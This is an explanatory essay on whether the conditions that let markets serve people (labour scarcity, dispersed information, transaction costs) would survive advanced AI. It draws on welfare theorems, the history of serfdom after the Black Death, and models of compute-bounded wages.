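# The conditions that make decentralised coordination work, and whether they survive advanced AI

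## What decentralised coordination is and how to test the conditions it rests on

Decentralised coordination is order that arises from many separate decisions, each guided by local incentives, with no one directing the whole. Adam Smith gave the standard illustration in *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He observed that people can count on the butcher, the brewer and the baker for their dinner because these tradesmen look after their own interest. The butcher need not know or like the customer. Smith thought the division of labour itself arose similarly, growing slowly out of people's habit of trading one thing for another, without anyone foreseeing the general wealth it would bring.

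The same kind of incentive can also harm strangers. A factory owner who pours waste into a river saves the cost of treating it, and the people who fish downstream bear the loss. Like the butcher, the owner compares private costs with private receipts, but those costs leave out the clean water the factory uses up, because the owner pays no one for it. Self-interest served strangers in Smith's case partly because the butcher pays for nearly everything the business uses up, including the animal, the shop and the assistant's time. A condition is a fact of this kind, without which local incentives would stop producing the good outcome.

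Markets, firms and states have often produced good results even though the people in them mostly followed their own interests. Several writers now suspect that this depended on conditions that advanced AI would remove. Advanced AI here means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable human work, including management and research. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) considers the narrower case of AI that can do a large share of cognitive work, and argues that the established theories of economic value took shape while labour, expertise, information and coordination were all scarce. *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, an opinion piece in Compact, gives the political version: defenders of free markets promised that competition would make everyone richer, and the leaders of the AI industry now warn of a "permanent underclass". Goldstein and Salib, in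 *Liberalism Forever*, examine the standard arguments for markets and democracy and conclude that most of their assumptions would still hold in a far future with transformative AI.

### Three meanings of a good outcome

Part of this disagreement comes from the word "good". It can mean that an outcome is Pareto efficient, so no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Economists' proofs are usually about efficiency in this sense. "Good" can also mean that most people have a decent living, or that people have influence over the institutions that govern them: they can vote a government out, leave an employer, or refuse to cooperate and have the refusal matter.

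An arrangement can easily satisfy one of these without the others. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, gives the example of a dictator who consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive. If no rearrangement could give the dictator more, and no slave could gain unless someone else lost, the arrangement is Pareto efficient. *Can Economics Rank Slavery Against Free Labor In Terms of Efficiency?* concludes more generally that neither Pareto efficiency nor the looser Kaldor-Hicks test, which approves a change if the winners could compensate the losers, can rank a slave-labour system against a free-labour one. Both tests start from a given assignment of property rights, and welfare economics has no other standard for ranking those assignments. People can also have good living standards without influence, since a ruler with enough oil revenue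 could pay every citizen a comfortable income and give none of them a say.

### What the welfare theorems guarantee

The two fundamental theorems of welfare economics are the most precise account of when local incentives produce efficiency. Blaug points out in *The Theorems of Welfare Economics* that several textbooks, including one that Harvard assigns to first-year graduate students, present the first theorem as a mathematical version of Smith's invisible hand.

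The first welfare theorem is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, provided that four things hold:

- Markets are complete, so that everything people care about has a price.
- Everyone takes prices as given, because no one is large enough to move them.
- There are no externalities, meaning effects on other people that no one pays for, such as the factory's waste.
- People always want a little more of something (economists call this local non-satiation).

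The proof is by contradiction. Let p be the equilibrium prices and x the bundle of goods that each person ends up with. Suppose another feasible arrangement gave each person a bundle x′ at least as good as x, and gave one person a strictly better one. That person's new bundle must cost more than the old one (p·x′ > p·x), or they would have bought it already. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as before (p·x′ ≥ p·x), because if a bundle that was as good had been cheaper, they could have spent the difference on something better still. Adding these up, the new arrangement is worth more than the old one at prices p. But firms are already maximising profit at those prices, so no feasible production plan is worth more, and the new arrangement cannot be feasible.

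The second welfare theorem is a partial converse of the first. Competitive markets can reach any Pareto efficient allocation, including a very equal one, if wealth is first redistributed in the right way. This requires stronger assumptions than the first theorem. Preferences and production must be convex, which roughly means that mixtures of workable plans are also workable and that there are no large economies of scale. The redistribution must use lump-sum transfers, whose size does not depend on anything the payer or recipient does, such as how much they work.

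Nobody believes that these assumptions hold exactly. Hammond notes that complete markets would require people to trade today for every future contingency, including the needs of grandchildren not yet born, and that running such a system might absorb almost all the world's resources. Economies of scale break convexity, and in making aircraft or chips they are so large that a few plants can supply the world. Pollution breaks it too, because once waste has killed all the fish, more waste does the fishers no further harm, whereas the theorem requires the extra damage to keep rising. Lump-sum transfers should ideally depend on what each person is able to earn, but governments cannot observe that, so they tax actual earnings, and people respond by changing how much they earn.

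Hammond therefore proposes a more lenient test, constrained efficiency. A market system passes if no real alternative could do better after accounting for the resources needed to organise it. *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* (1991) reviews a theorem by Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz that market economies with imperfect information and incomplete markets fail even this test. The welfare theorems are best read as a list of conditions that must hold, or nearly hold, before anyone can infer efficiency from competition.

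### Efficiency promises no one a living

Suppose the assumptions did hold in an economy with one worker and one owner of capital. Output is 100, of which the worker gets 60 and the owner gets 40. Then the owner automates. Output rises to 300, but a machine can now do the worker's job at a cost of 5, so no one will pay the worker more than that. The owner gets the other 295. If a person needs 10 to stay alive, the worker cannot survive on this income. The outcome is still Pareto efficient, because raising the worker's income from 5 to 10 would make the owner worse off by 5.

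Every division of the 300 is efficient, as long as both people want more. The owner could give the worker 55, which would bring the worker back to 60 and leave the owner with 240, six times as much as before. The second theorem shows that such a transfer is compatible with competitive markets, but it gives no reason for the owner to agree to one or for a government to insist on it.

The usual theory avoids this case by assuming that everyone could survive without trading. Since no one has to accept a trade that leaves them worse off, anyone who can survive alone can also survive in a market. In bargaining terms, everyone has a survivable outside option, which is what a person can get by refusing a deal and doing the next best thing. Few people outside self-sufficient peasant households have one. *Walrasian Equilibrium without Survival* (Coles and Hammond, 1993) drops the assumption and shows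 that competitive equilibria still exist in a large population with varied needs, and are still Pareto efficient, even when some people starve. On their account, such starvation is not a market failure.

Their example is a model of a farming economy. The figures used here are not theirs and are only for illustration. There are 100 farmers, each of whom can work for four months and needs one ration of food to survive. Each acre takes one month of labour and yields one ration.

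Suppose first that there are 500 acres. The farmers can supply 400 months of labour between them, so some land lies idle and its rent falls to zero. A month of work earns a full ration. Everyone eats four rations, whoever owns the land.

Now suppose there are only 200 acres, and 80 farmers own 2.5 acres each. They can work all the land themselves with time to spare, so the wage falls to zero and the 20 landless farmers starve, although the harvest is twice what 100 people need. If 40 farmers owned all the land, they would have to hire ten of the 60 landless farmers. Those ten would survive on exactly one ration each, and the other 50 would starve.

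A person who owns nothing can live by working while labour is scarce relative to land, but once labour is in surplus, survival depends on ownership. Advanced AI could bring about the same change by adding machine labour until human labour is no longer scarce.

Coles and Hammond also worked out which remedies succeed. Redistributing the land works, and so does a tax on land rents that pays for an equal grant to everyone. In the case with 80 owners, a tax of one half raises 100 rations, one for each person, and leaves each owner with 2.25. Everyone lives, even though the wage is still zero. A food subsidy financed by taxes on land or wages has no effect, because producers' prices adjust until consumers face the same prices as before. This last result depends on the model's assumption that land and labour are used in fixed proportions. The model is also static, while real famines unfold over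 months. It shows that efficiency and mass destitution can occur together, but how likely that is depends on facts the model takes as given.

In separate work, Hammond found that whether everyone survives in equilibrium depends on an additional assumption, similar to what the economist Lionel McKenzie called irreducibility. Roughly, irreducibility means that every group of people has something to offer that the rest want. This is probably the closest the formal theory comes to the claim that ordinary people do well because others need their work.

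### When AI systems do the choosing

The welfare theorems also assume that the people who choose are the people whose welfare counts, and that machines are only equipment. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the first theorem for economies in which an AI system may be a tool, a delegate acting for a person, an independent decision-maker, or a being whose own welfare matters. If an AI agent shops for someone by pursuing a learned approximation of what that person wants, every market can clear while the person ends up with the wrong goods. Perrier shows that, under some regularity conditions, the loss is at most twice the largest gap between the agent's objective and the person's welfare, measured over the bundles the person can afford. The outcome is also no longer guaranteed to be efficient if firms can reshape their customers' wants without paying for it or being regulated,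 or if buyers can no longer tell genuine certificates from generated ones. Perrier accepts that economists already know these problems as agency costs, externalities and hidden quality, but argues that AI would make them far more common.

Perrier's second *Post-AGI Economies* paper (2026) does the same for the second theorem. In that theorem, a government calculates a transfer and the prices that go with it, makes the transfer, and then people trade. If an AI system can change what people want between the calculation and the trading, the prices no longer support the intended result. Systems that copy or rewrite themselves cause a similar problem, because the participants or their preferences may change after the calculation. The government would then have to settle rights and oversight together with prices and transfers, and could no longer handle fairness separately from efficiency. The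 standard proofs rely on the conditions that these systems can break. Breaking one removes the guarantee, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inefficient. Even if all the conditions held, the worker would still have 5.

### Three candidate conditions

The explanations that this reference examines rest on three conditions. One is labour scarcity, which means that human work is in short supply relative to demand, so employers and rulers must compete for people. An employer who pays too little loses workers to a rival. The thesis of gradual disempowerment extends this argument to politics. It holds that people lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that scarcity sustains wage premiums, so these can disappear even while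 as many people work as before. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds this pattern in a model with fourteen human workers. When AI of average human ability enters, all fourteen stay employed, but the extra pay they earned from being scarce shrinks. Unemployment figures could therefore fail to show the change.

Another candidate is dispersed information, meaning that knowledge relevant to economic decisions is spread among many people. A shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, and a machinist knows which lathe runs hot. Prices let each of them act on such knowledge without reporting it to anyone, and the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect it all. As long as no planner can, even a ruler or an owner who cares only about output has a reason to leave many decisions to others. Dispersed information is directly connected to efficiency but more loosely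 to living standards and influence, since someone may hold valuable knowledge and still be in a poor position to bargain over it.

Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, writing an agreement and enforcing it. Ronald Coase traced the existence of firms partly to the cost of using markets, and *The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes from this that automating search, contracting and monitoring would move the boundary between firms and markets. High transaction costs can do harm or good. They help to explain the polluted river, since Hammond treats pollution as the symptom of a missing market and traces missing markets to transaction costs and private information. If the fishers could easily organise and make a deal with the factory owner, they might not need a regulator. But the same costs also hinder employers who want to agree on low wages, or a small group that wants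 to run an industry or a government together. Lowering transaction costs could therefore both improve efficiency and weaken people's influence.

### Five questions for any such claim

A claim that good results depended on some condition, and that AI will remove it, combines several steps. To separate them, we can ask the same five questions about each condition.

1. Which outcome is meant? "AI will break the market economy" may be true of living standards and false of efficiency, as in the case where output rises to 300.

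2. Which local incentive produces it? The answer should name someone who acts and the reason for acting. "Employers raise pay because a rival would otherwise hire their staff" is an answer of this kind, and "capitalism raises living standards" is not.

3. Which condition does that incentive need? The rival's offer is a threat only if workers are hard to replace.

4. What would AI have to do to remove the condition, and at what cost? Different conditions fall to different abilities. *Organizing Intelligence* varies the skill of AI at tasks separately from its ability to coordinate. In that model, greater task skill lowers production costs but does not increase the best size for an AI firm, while better coordination does. AI that was excellent at tasks and poor at coordination might thus lower wages without concentrating production. Cost matters just as much, because a machine that can do a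 job for more than the worker charges puts little pressure on the wage.

5. What else would keep the incentive alive? Some other scarcity might do the same work, or an institution might.

Current writing on AI disagrees most about the last question. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of carrying out tasks will fall towards zero while goods that rely on human verification, provenance or human connection become relatively more expensive. If so, some human work will stay scarce. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) questions a related idea, that human judgement will remain the expensive complement to cheap prediction. Models that rank job applicants or draft legal briefs already supply competent-looking judgement at almost no extra cost per case. The two positions are closer than they appear, since judgement that merely looks competent still needs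 checking. It is unclear whether people will do that checking and how many it would take.

Ruan lists other things that would probably stay scarce, including energy, land, minerals and computing capacity, and expects prices to keep reflecting their scarcity. This supports efficiency but does much less for the worker with 5, because the income from scarce land or computing capacity goes to the owners.

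One of two easy errors in answering these questions is to treat a condition that helped as one that was necessary. In the farming economy with 200 acres and a land tax, everyone eats even at a wage of zero, but someone who had seen only the economy with 500 acres might well conclude that people cannot live unless labour is scarce. The same mistake is easy to make with history, because higher wages, mass schooling, wider voting rights and better machines arrived in the industrial countries within a few generations of one another, and almost any of them can look indispensable.

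The other error is to assume that when a condition disappears, the outcome must disappear too. Goldstein and Salib use the example of Karl Marx, who identified real forces in early industrial society, such as downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them forward to a crisis. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his time, which Goldstein and Salib credit to growth under property rights and freedom of contract, and to the welfare states that democracies built. The example is a fair warning against simple extrapolation. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because industrial economies kept needing workers throughout the period, so Marx's failed forecast doesn't test what happens once they stop needing them.

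A replacement also needs someone with a reason to provide it. The land tax in the farming economy is arithmetically feasible, but the model gives the 80 landowners no motive to accept it. Coles and Hammond doubt that private charity would be enough, since each donor can leave the giving to others. Anyone who expects a good outcome to outlast the condition it once depended on should therefore be able to name the new incentive that would sustain it, and that incentive will depend on conditions of its own.

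## Whether scarce labour has given workers better terms

The best-known test of whether scarce labour helps workers is the Black Death, the plague that crossed Europe between 1347 and 1351. *Pandemics and Political Development* (Gingerich and Vogler, 2021) puts the deaths at 30 to 60 percent of the population. Employers had fewer people to choose from, and each remaining worker had more land to work with because fields, ploughs and buildings survived. Real wages rose and serfdom died out in most of western Europe, but in much of eastern Europe lords forced free peasants into serfdom.

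Serfs were peasants whose lord could forbid them to leave the estate. This let the lord demand more labour or money than custom or competition would have allowed.

### England and the lands east of the Elbe

English employers resisted higher wages. The Statute of Labourers (1351) was meant to hold pay at its level before the plague. Lords charged impossible fees for permission to leave an estate, and in some places they raised rents. According to Brenner's *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976), this campaign had clearly failed by 1400. Serfs kept running away and rebelling through the fifteenth century, until serfdom ended. Gingerich and Vogler estimate that real wages in western Europe stayed higher for about 250 years. England's population took even longer to recover, returning to its late-thirteenth-century level by the end of the seventeenth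 century, according to Brenner.

East of the river Elbe, which runs through Germany to the North Sea, peasants instead lost their freedom. According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, this "second serfdom" lasted from the late fifteenth or sixteenth century to the eighteenth in Prussia, Poland, Lithuania, Russia, Bohemia, Hungary and several neighbouring lands. The notes also record that the lords who had first colonised the region offered full freedom to attract peasant settlers. Scarce labour led those lords to offer freedom, but labour was also scarce when their successors took it away.

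### Why a shortage of workers can lead to serfdom

In *The Causes of Slavery*, Domar (1969) gave an economic reason for the eastern outcome. Suppose anyone can take up empty land and grow ten sacks of grain a year on it. A landowner must then offer at least ten sacks to hire a worker. But the hired worker also grows ten, so the owner earns nothing.

Now suppose the government gives all the land to a small class of owners. Peasants have to work for somebody, but the owners still compete for them. Land is so plentiful that one more worker adds almost ten sacks to any estate, and the owners bid wages up to nearly that. The owners get a large income only if the government also forbids peasants to move. Then an owner can leave each peasant enough to live on, say four sacks, and keep six.

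Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, though any two can. The American North had free land and free farmers, and therefore no large landlord class. Muscovite Russia also had free land, but its government wanted landlords. Russia was at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden for 50 of the years between 1492 and 1595. The government gave its soldiers estates because it could not pay them from taxes. But peasants were leaving the central regions for better soil along the Volga, which Russia began to conquer in 1552. The great nobles outbid the soldiers for the peasants who stayed, so the soldiers pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. Russian peasants had been free before 1550, but within a hundred years they had become serfs.

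Domar acknowledged that this argument treats the government's decision as given, so free land is neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom. A fall in population makes peasants better off if they keep their freedom, but it also gives landowners a reason to take that freedom away. The model cannot determine which effect is stronger. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* later formalised the hypothesis in a model where the initial distribution of land rights also matters.

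Domar also admitted that the hypothesis did little to explain why serfdom did not return to England after the plague. He considered whether lords had switched to sheep, which need few workers, but legal wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. He therefore turned to a political explanation. The plague probably hit some estates much harder than others, and a lord who had lost most of his tenants would want other lords' tenants to be free to move. Landowners with such different interests were unlikely to press the government together.

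The argument also implies that serfdom can decline when labour is abundant. As population grows, an extra worker eventually produces little more than it costs to keep a person alive. A free worker then costs hardly more than a serf and is less trouble, so lords have little to gain from serfdom and can live on rent. Domar thought this fitted western Europe around 1300, when serfdom was declining in a crowded countryside. Peasants could gain their freedom this way, but only while they stayed poor. Labour scarcity may therefore matter more for living standards than for personal freedom.

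### Brenner's case for class power

Brenner wrote mainly against historians who explained the end of serfdom by the fall in population. He pointed out that a shortage of peasants gave them the means to bargain for freedom but also gave lords a motive to tie them to the land. Supply and demand therefore could not determine the outcome, which on Brenner's account depended on which class could impose its will.

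Catalonia best supports Brenner's argument. Its landlords, clergy and urban elite passed laws to stop peasants moving, and well past 1450 these seemed likely to succeed. But peasants raised armies, and a settlement in 1486 gave them personal freedom and full rights to the vacant farms they had occupied. Brenner found that outcomes also varied when population was rising. In the thirteenth century, lords in England used the competition for land to demand more from unfree tenants. Around Paris, the most densely populated part of France, peasants won their freedom in the same century and from then on owed only a fixed rent, however many people were looking for land.

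For Germany, at least, Brenner judges a class's power by how villages were organised before the struggle over serfdom. Judging it only by who won would make this explanation circular. In the west, villagers managed shared grazing land and crop rotations together. From there they went on to fix rents, replace the lord's mayor with elected magistrates, and secure these gains in written charters. In the east, where lords had planned the settlements, such charters are very rare. Villages were smaller, usually answered to a single lord and generally had no common land. East Prussia, the only eastern region that rebelled in 1525, had unusually strong village communities. The revolt failed, as most large ones did, and Brenner gives more weight to the slow resistance of individual villages.

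He was sceptical of the common view that western serfs escaped to the towns. Towns held more than a tenth of the population in only a few regions, their guilds restricted who could work, and few runaways had the money or skill to set up a trade. The large towns of Brandenburg, Pomerania and Prussia apparently did not object when nobles asked them to pass laws against runaways. But the economic historian Michael Postan and others argued, according to VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, that peasants could instead move to farms the plague had left empty.

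### A model in which scarcity works both ways

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines the two effects in one model. A lord decides how much to invest in force, such as guards, and at the same time offers his one worker a contract with a bonus for a good harvest and a punishment for a bad one. A worker who refuses suffers harm g while escaping and then receives the outside option u, so the contract must be worth at least u − g to the worker.

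Each extra unit of threatened harm lets the lord cut the bonus by one unit. This saves money only after a good harvest, because the lord pays no bonus after a bad one. If the worker's effort makes a good harvest 90 percent likely, a threat of 2 saves the lord 1.8 on average, compared with 1 if a good harvest is only 50 percent likely. So a lord who wants hard work has more reason to use force. The lord keeps adding threats until one more unit costs as much as it saves on average, which equals the probability of a good harvest.

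A fall in population changes this calculation in two opposing ways. Fewer workers produce less grain, so its price rises. A good harvest is then worth more, so the lord wants more effort and force becomes more useful. But free employers outside the estate are also short of workers, so they pay more. The lord must offer a better contract to keep the worker, which makes effort more expensive. The lord therefore settles for less effort, pays the bonus less often, and gains less from threats.

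Scarce labour increases coercion if it directly raises the value of a good harvest by more than it raises the wage in free work, and reduces it if the wage rises by more. The figures below are made up for illustration. In both cases the population falls by a third.

| | Before | After, with many free employers | After, with strong grain exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a good harvest | 20 | 22 | 28 |
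| Wage in free work | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Difference | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Effect on coercion | | falls | rises |

A high free wage is of little use to a worker who cannot reach it. In the model, a runaway ends up with another coercive lord with probability γ and finds free work at wage w otherwise. If all lords use the same threat g, the outside option is

u = w − g × γ / (1 − γ).

Suppose free work pays 10 and every lord threatens workers with harm worth 2. If half of all runaways end up under another lord, a worker's outside option is worth 8. If four in five do, it is worth only 2, even though free workers still earn 10.

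In the model, a coerced worker also gains little from being productive. The worker ends up with u − g, and a more productive lord uses more force, so the worker is better off with a less productive lord. Coercion always lowers the combined welfare of lord and worker, because the lord spends resources on taking from the worker.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that the plague mainly improved workers' outside options in the west. In the east, peasants had few towns to run to and western Europe was buying more of their grain, so the value of the harvest probably rose more than outside options did. They present this as plausible but do not test it. Some of Brenner's evidence counts against the grain explanation. Serfdom began to tighten in the east while trade was stagnant, and peasants in north-western Germany kept control of their grain as the export market grew. Brenner's point about village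 organisation fits the model better. A village that can resist together raises the cost of force, which the model takes as given, and a higher cost reduces coercion at any level of scarcity.

### Plague deaths and later politics in Germany

All of this assumes that labour was similarly scarce in east and west, which may be wrong. Brenner reports a falling population in the east from the late fourteenth century, but Gingerich and Vogler find that the plague reached the eastern German lands late and left many towns there relatively unaffected. Death rates also varied widely elsewhere in Germany. Bremen lost between half and two-thirds of its people, while Nuremberg lost about a tenth.

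Gingerich and Vogler argue that whether a labour shortage improves workers' terms depends on its size. Lords can hold wages down only if they agree not to hire each other's peasants. Such an agreement can last after a mild shortage. After a severe one, a lord may have to choose between losing the crop and taking a neighbour's workers, and the agreement collapses. Guarding each remaining peasant also becomes more expensive, because the cost of guards is spread over fewer peasants.

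To test this, they gave every German district a score for its exposure to the plague. The score adds up the death rates in all towns with recorded outbreaks and gives nearby towns more weight:

exposure = sum over towns of (death rate) × (1 − distance)^k

Distance runs from 0 to 1, and k takes five values from 3 to 15, with higher values giving distant towns less weight. With k = 3, an outbreak that killed half a town adds 0.36 to the score at a distance of 0.1 and 0.06 at a distance of 0.5. They included surrounding towns because workers move, so if only one town was badly hit, it could soon refill from its neighbours. They then compared the scores with much later outcomes, with and without controls for trade routes, altitude and earlier town size.

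| Outcome | Change for one standard deviation more exposure |
|---|---|
| Large estates as a share of farms, Prussia, 1816 | 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Farm servants as a share of the population, Prussia, 1816–1819 | 1.2 to 2.0 points lower |
| Inequality of landholding, late nineteenth century (Gini index, 0 to 1) | 0.04 to 0.06 lower |
| Conservative Party vote, 1871 | 10.6 to 14.1 points lower |
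| Nazi vote, 1930 | 1.7 to 2.8 points lower |
| Nazi vote, July 1932 | 3.4 to 8.8 points lower |

The Conservative Party of 1871 defended the privileges of landed nobles and opposed popular democracy. Gingerich and Vogler also looked for effects closer in time to the plague. Among 325 towns, one standard deviation more exposure to the plague raised the odds of introducing local elections between 1300 and 1500 by 38 to 77 percent. These elections were usually open only to men with property. With a full set of controls, the sample shrinks to 86 towns, and in two of the five versions the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

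Exposure to the plague fell from west to east, but so did other things that could also explain the results, such as the strength of the village institutions that Brenner described. Gingerich and Vogler reran the main analysis with controls for Prussia, farming potential and political borders before the plague, and the results held. However, the study did not measure wages as an outcome, so it cannot show directly that scarce labour linked the plague to the outcomes it did measure. Dittmar and Bosshart, in *Political Competition and Economic Divergence*, also find that eastern and western German cities diverged after the plague. Construction and manufacturing in the east fell by a third relative to earlier trends and to the west, and local self-government advanced only in the west. They attribute the divergence to regional differences in politics.

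If Gingerich and Vogler are right, eastern Germany is no longer a clear counterexample, because its labour shortage was milder. Russia is still one, because its central regions emptied and lords competed fiercely for the peasants who remained, yet serfdom followed. This was probably because the state banned peasants from moving. Lords therefore did not have to rely on a voluntary agreement, and none could profit by offering better terms to attract another lord's peasants.

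### When employers needed skilled workers

Workers can also become scarce without a fall in population, if employers' machines need more skill than the workforce has. Galor and Moav (2006) argue in *Das Human-Kapital* that this is why industrial employers came to support public schooling. An earlier version of the paper linked the growth of capital to an increasing relative scarcity of labour.

They start from the claim that machines are more profitable when skilled people run them. The gains from schooling one person eventually shrink, so a country gets more skill from teaching many people than from teaching a few for longer. Poor families cannot borrow to pay for school, and a manufacturer who pays for it may lose the pupils to a competitor. James Kitson, a Leeds ironmaster, made that complaint to a parliamentary committee in 1867–1868. Employers therefore had a selfish reason to want the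 state to pay for schooling, even if much of the tax fell on them.

The timing in England fits reasonably well. In 1841 only 4.9 percent of male workers and 2.2 percent of female workers had jobs that strictly required literacy, and the state spent little on schools. The share of children aged 5 to 14 in primary school rose from 11 percent in 1855 to 25 percent in 1870, as industry's demand for skill grew. At the Paris Exhibition of 1867, British manufacturers led in only 10 of 90 classes, which made employers worry about technical education.

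Galor and Moav also studied the vote on the Balfour Act of 1902, which created publicly supported secondary schools. Members of Parliament from counties with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to support it. The theory predicts this, but the pattern doesn't isolate employers' influence, because many working men could vote by then and parents in such counties had their own reasons to want secondary schools. Galor and Moav accept that religion, social control and military needs lay behind earlier school reforms, and other economists explain nineteenth-century reforms as concessions to avert revolt. Their evidence makes it likely that employers' need for skill helped spread schooling, but not that schooling would have stayed rare without it.

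This route to better terms required much less conflict than the end of serfdom, because owners of capital expected to profit from what workers gained. But it depended more narrowly on employers' need for skilled workers, since an employer whose machines run without them has no such reason to pay for schools.

### Scarcity together with an outside option

Scarcity helped peasants where they could leave for another employer, as in England, or where they could organise well enough to make it hard for lords to use force, as in Catalonia and western Germany. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker gets u − g, where u is the value of the worker's outside option and g is the amount of coercion. Being able to leave raises u, and organisation lowers g. Where the state enforced the lords' claims or the villages were weak, a shortage of workers could leave peasants worse off. Workers therefore need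 an outside option they can use, as well as scarcity, to get better terms.

An English peasant who ran away from one estate could find a place on another because its lord was also short of tenants. If advanced AI left no employer short of workers, people could keep the legal right to quit but lose the rival offers that make it valuable. Forced labour might well become rarer, since on Domar's argument employers gain little from holding people whose work is worth no more than it costs to support them. But a person who refused a deal would then depend on what they owned or what a government guaranteed them, as the landless farmers did in Coles and Hammond's model.

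## What happens to wages when machines can do the work

Economists' standard reply to the fear that employers will stop needing people is comparative advantage, David Ricardo's 1817 principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a person can draft one contract or sort two boxes of files, while an AI system running on one chip can draft 20 contracts or sort four boxes. The AI is faster at both jobs, but it gives up five contracts for each box it sorts, while the person gives up only half a contract. If the person and the chip's owner agree to trade three contracts for each sorted box, the person gets six contracts for an hour of sorting, compared with the one they could have drafted. The chip's owner gives up three contracts per box instead of five.

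Both sides gain, but only compared with not trading. The chip could sort in half an hour the two boxes that the person sorts in an hour, so its owner will never pay more for them than half a chip-hour costs. If a chip-hour rents for 2 dollars, the person earns at most 1 dollar an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees that some work is worth giving to people, but not that the pay covers food and rent. Someone who can live without trading loses nothing by this, but the landless farmers in Coles and Hammond's model can't live without trading.

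### Which work AI takes over

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where wages settle when AI can compete for every job. The model assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, including physical work, given enough compute (computing capacity and the energy to run it). It also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

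X = L + Q / α

where L is human labour, Q is the compute assigned to the work, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. For some jobs α may be enormous, but it is always finite.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. As the economy grows, either the amount of it keeps rising or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples, though the boundary depends on what people want in the future.

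In the model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. This is compatible with comparative advantage, although many people take that principle to mean that AI and humans would each specialise. Suppose AI made all the goods and only people delivered them. If compute grew and the number of people didn't, undelivered goods would pile up and each extra delivery would become more valuable, until it was worth moving some compute into deliveries. Ricardo's example requires only one of the two trading countries to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods, and its production costs set their relative price.

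Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, the formula for output changes. If all work is of this kind, output is

Y = A × (Q + the sum over skills of CEU × H)

Before AI, output depends on labour multiplied by machines, so machines without people produce nothing. After AI, it depends on the sum of the two, with each worker counted as a quantity of compute. For a worker with a given skill, that quantity is CEU (compute-equivalent units), the compute it would take to replace them at the most compute-intensive task they can do. Their wage is therefore the value of the compute they save, A × CEU, where A is the output from one more unit of compute.

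### The compute ceiling on wages

The most an employer will pay for an hour of work, in dollars, is the price of a chip-hour times the number of chip-hours needed to do the same work. If one chip-hour is enough and costs 2 dollars, the wage ceiling is 2 dollars an hour. The table shows the ceiling for different values of both numbers, which are only illustrative.

| Chip-hours to replace an hour of work | Ceiling at $0.50 a chip-hour | Ceiling at $2 | Ceiling at $8 |
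|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.05 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| 1 | $0.50 | $2 | $8 |
| 5 | $2.50 | $10 | $40 |
| 20 | $10 | $40 | $160 |

At 2 dollars a chip-hour, a system that needs 20 chip-hours to do a job costs 40 dollars, more than a worker who earns 30 dollars for it, while a system that needs only five costs 10. Better algorithms reduce the number of chip-hours needed, and more chips reduce the price of each. But economists at Citadel Securities argue that if companies all automate at once, demand for computing power will push up its price, according to an opinion piece in GeekWire. A rise from 2 to 8 dollars a chip-hour would raise the cost of the five-chip-hour system from 10 to 40 dollars, making the 30-dollar worker competitive again until chip makers caught up.

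Some work may stay human because automating it isn't worth the compute. Fortune (2026) took the model to mean that most of what people do for a living is not important enough to replace. Restrepo thinks large parts of the labour market might carry on unchanged. But people in these jobs earn less than the ceiling, since otherwise firms would automate the work. In the model, firms leave this work to people because so many are available that their wages are low.

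### Why wages can rise before they fall

Suppose a consulting report takes one hour of research and one hour of review, and sells for 60 dollars. A worker who does both earns 30 dollars an hour. Then AI learns to do the research in one chip-hour, at a cost of 2 dollars. The worker can now review one report every hour, and if the price of a report stays at 60 dollars, 58 dollars is left for the wage. Later AI learns to do the review in one chip-hour too. Competition cuts the price of a report to 4 dollars, the cost of two chip-hours, and the wage falls to 2 dollars an hour.

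| Stage | Hourly wage | Price of a report | Reports that an hour's wage buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do both tasks | $30 | $60 | 0.5 |
| AI does the research | $58 | $60 | 0.97 |
| AI can do both | $2 | $4 | 0.5 |

Automating part of a job can therefore raise pay as long as the rest still needs a person. A worker in the second stage could correctly conclude that AI and labour are complements, but this would stop being true once AI could also do the reviewing.

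Whether the fall is sudden depends on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust smoothly if compute is the constraint and abruptly if AI's abilities are, according to *Discussion*, a comment on the model by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026). When compute is scarce, firms automate a task only once they have compute to spare. Total wages then rise throughout the transition, although pay in a particular occupation dips while AI takes over one of its tasks. When compute is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers whose last remaining task has just been automated lose their scarcity premium at once, as the reviewers do.

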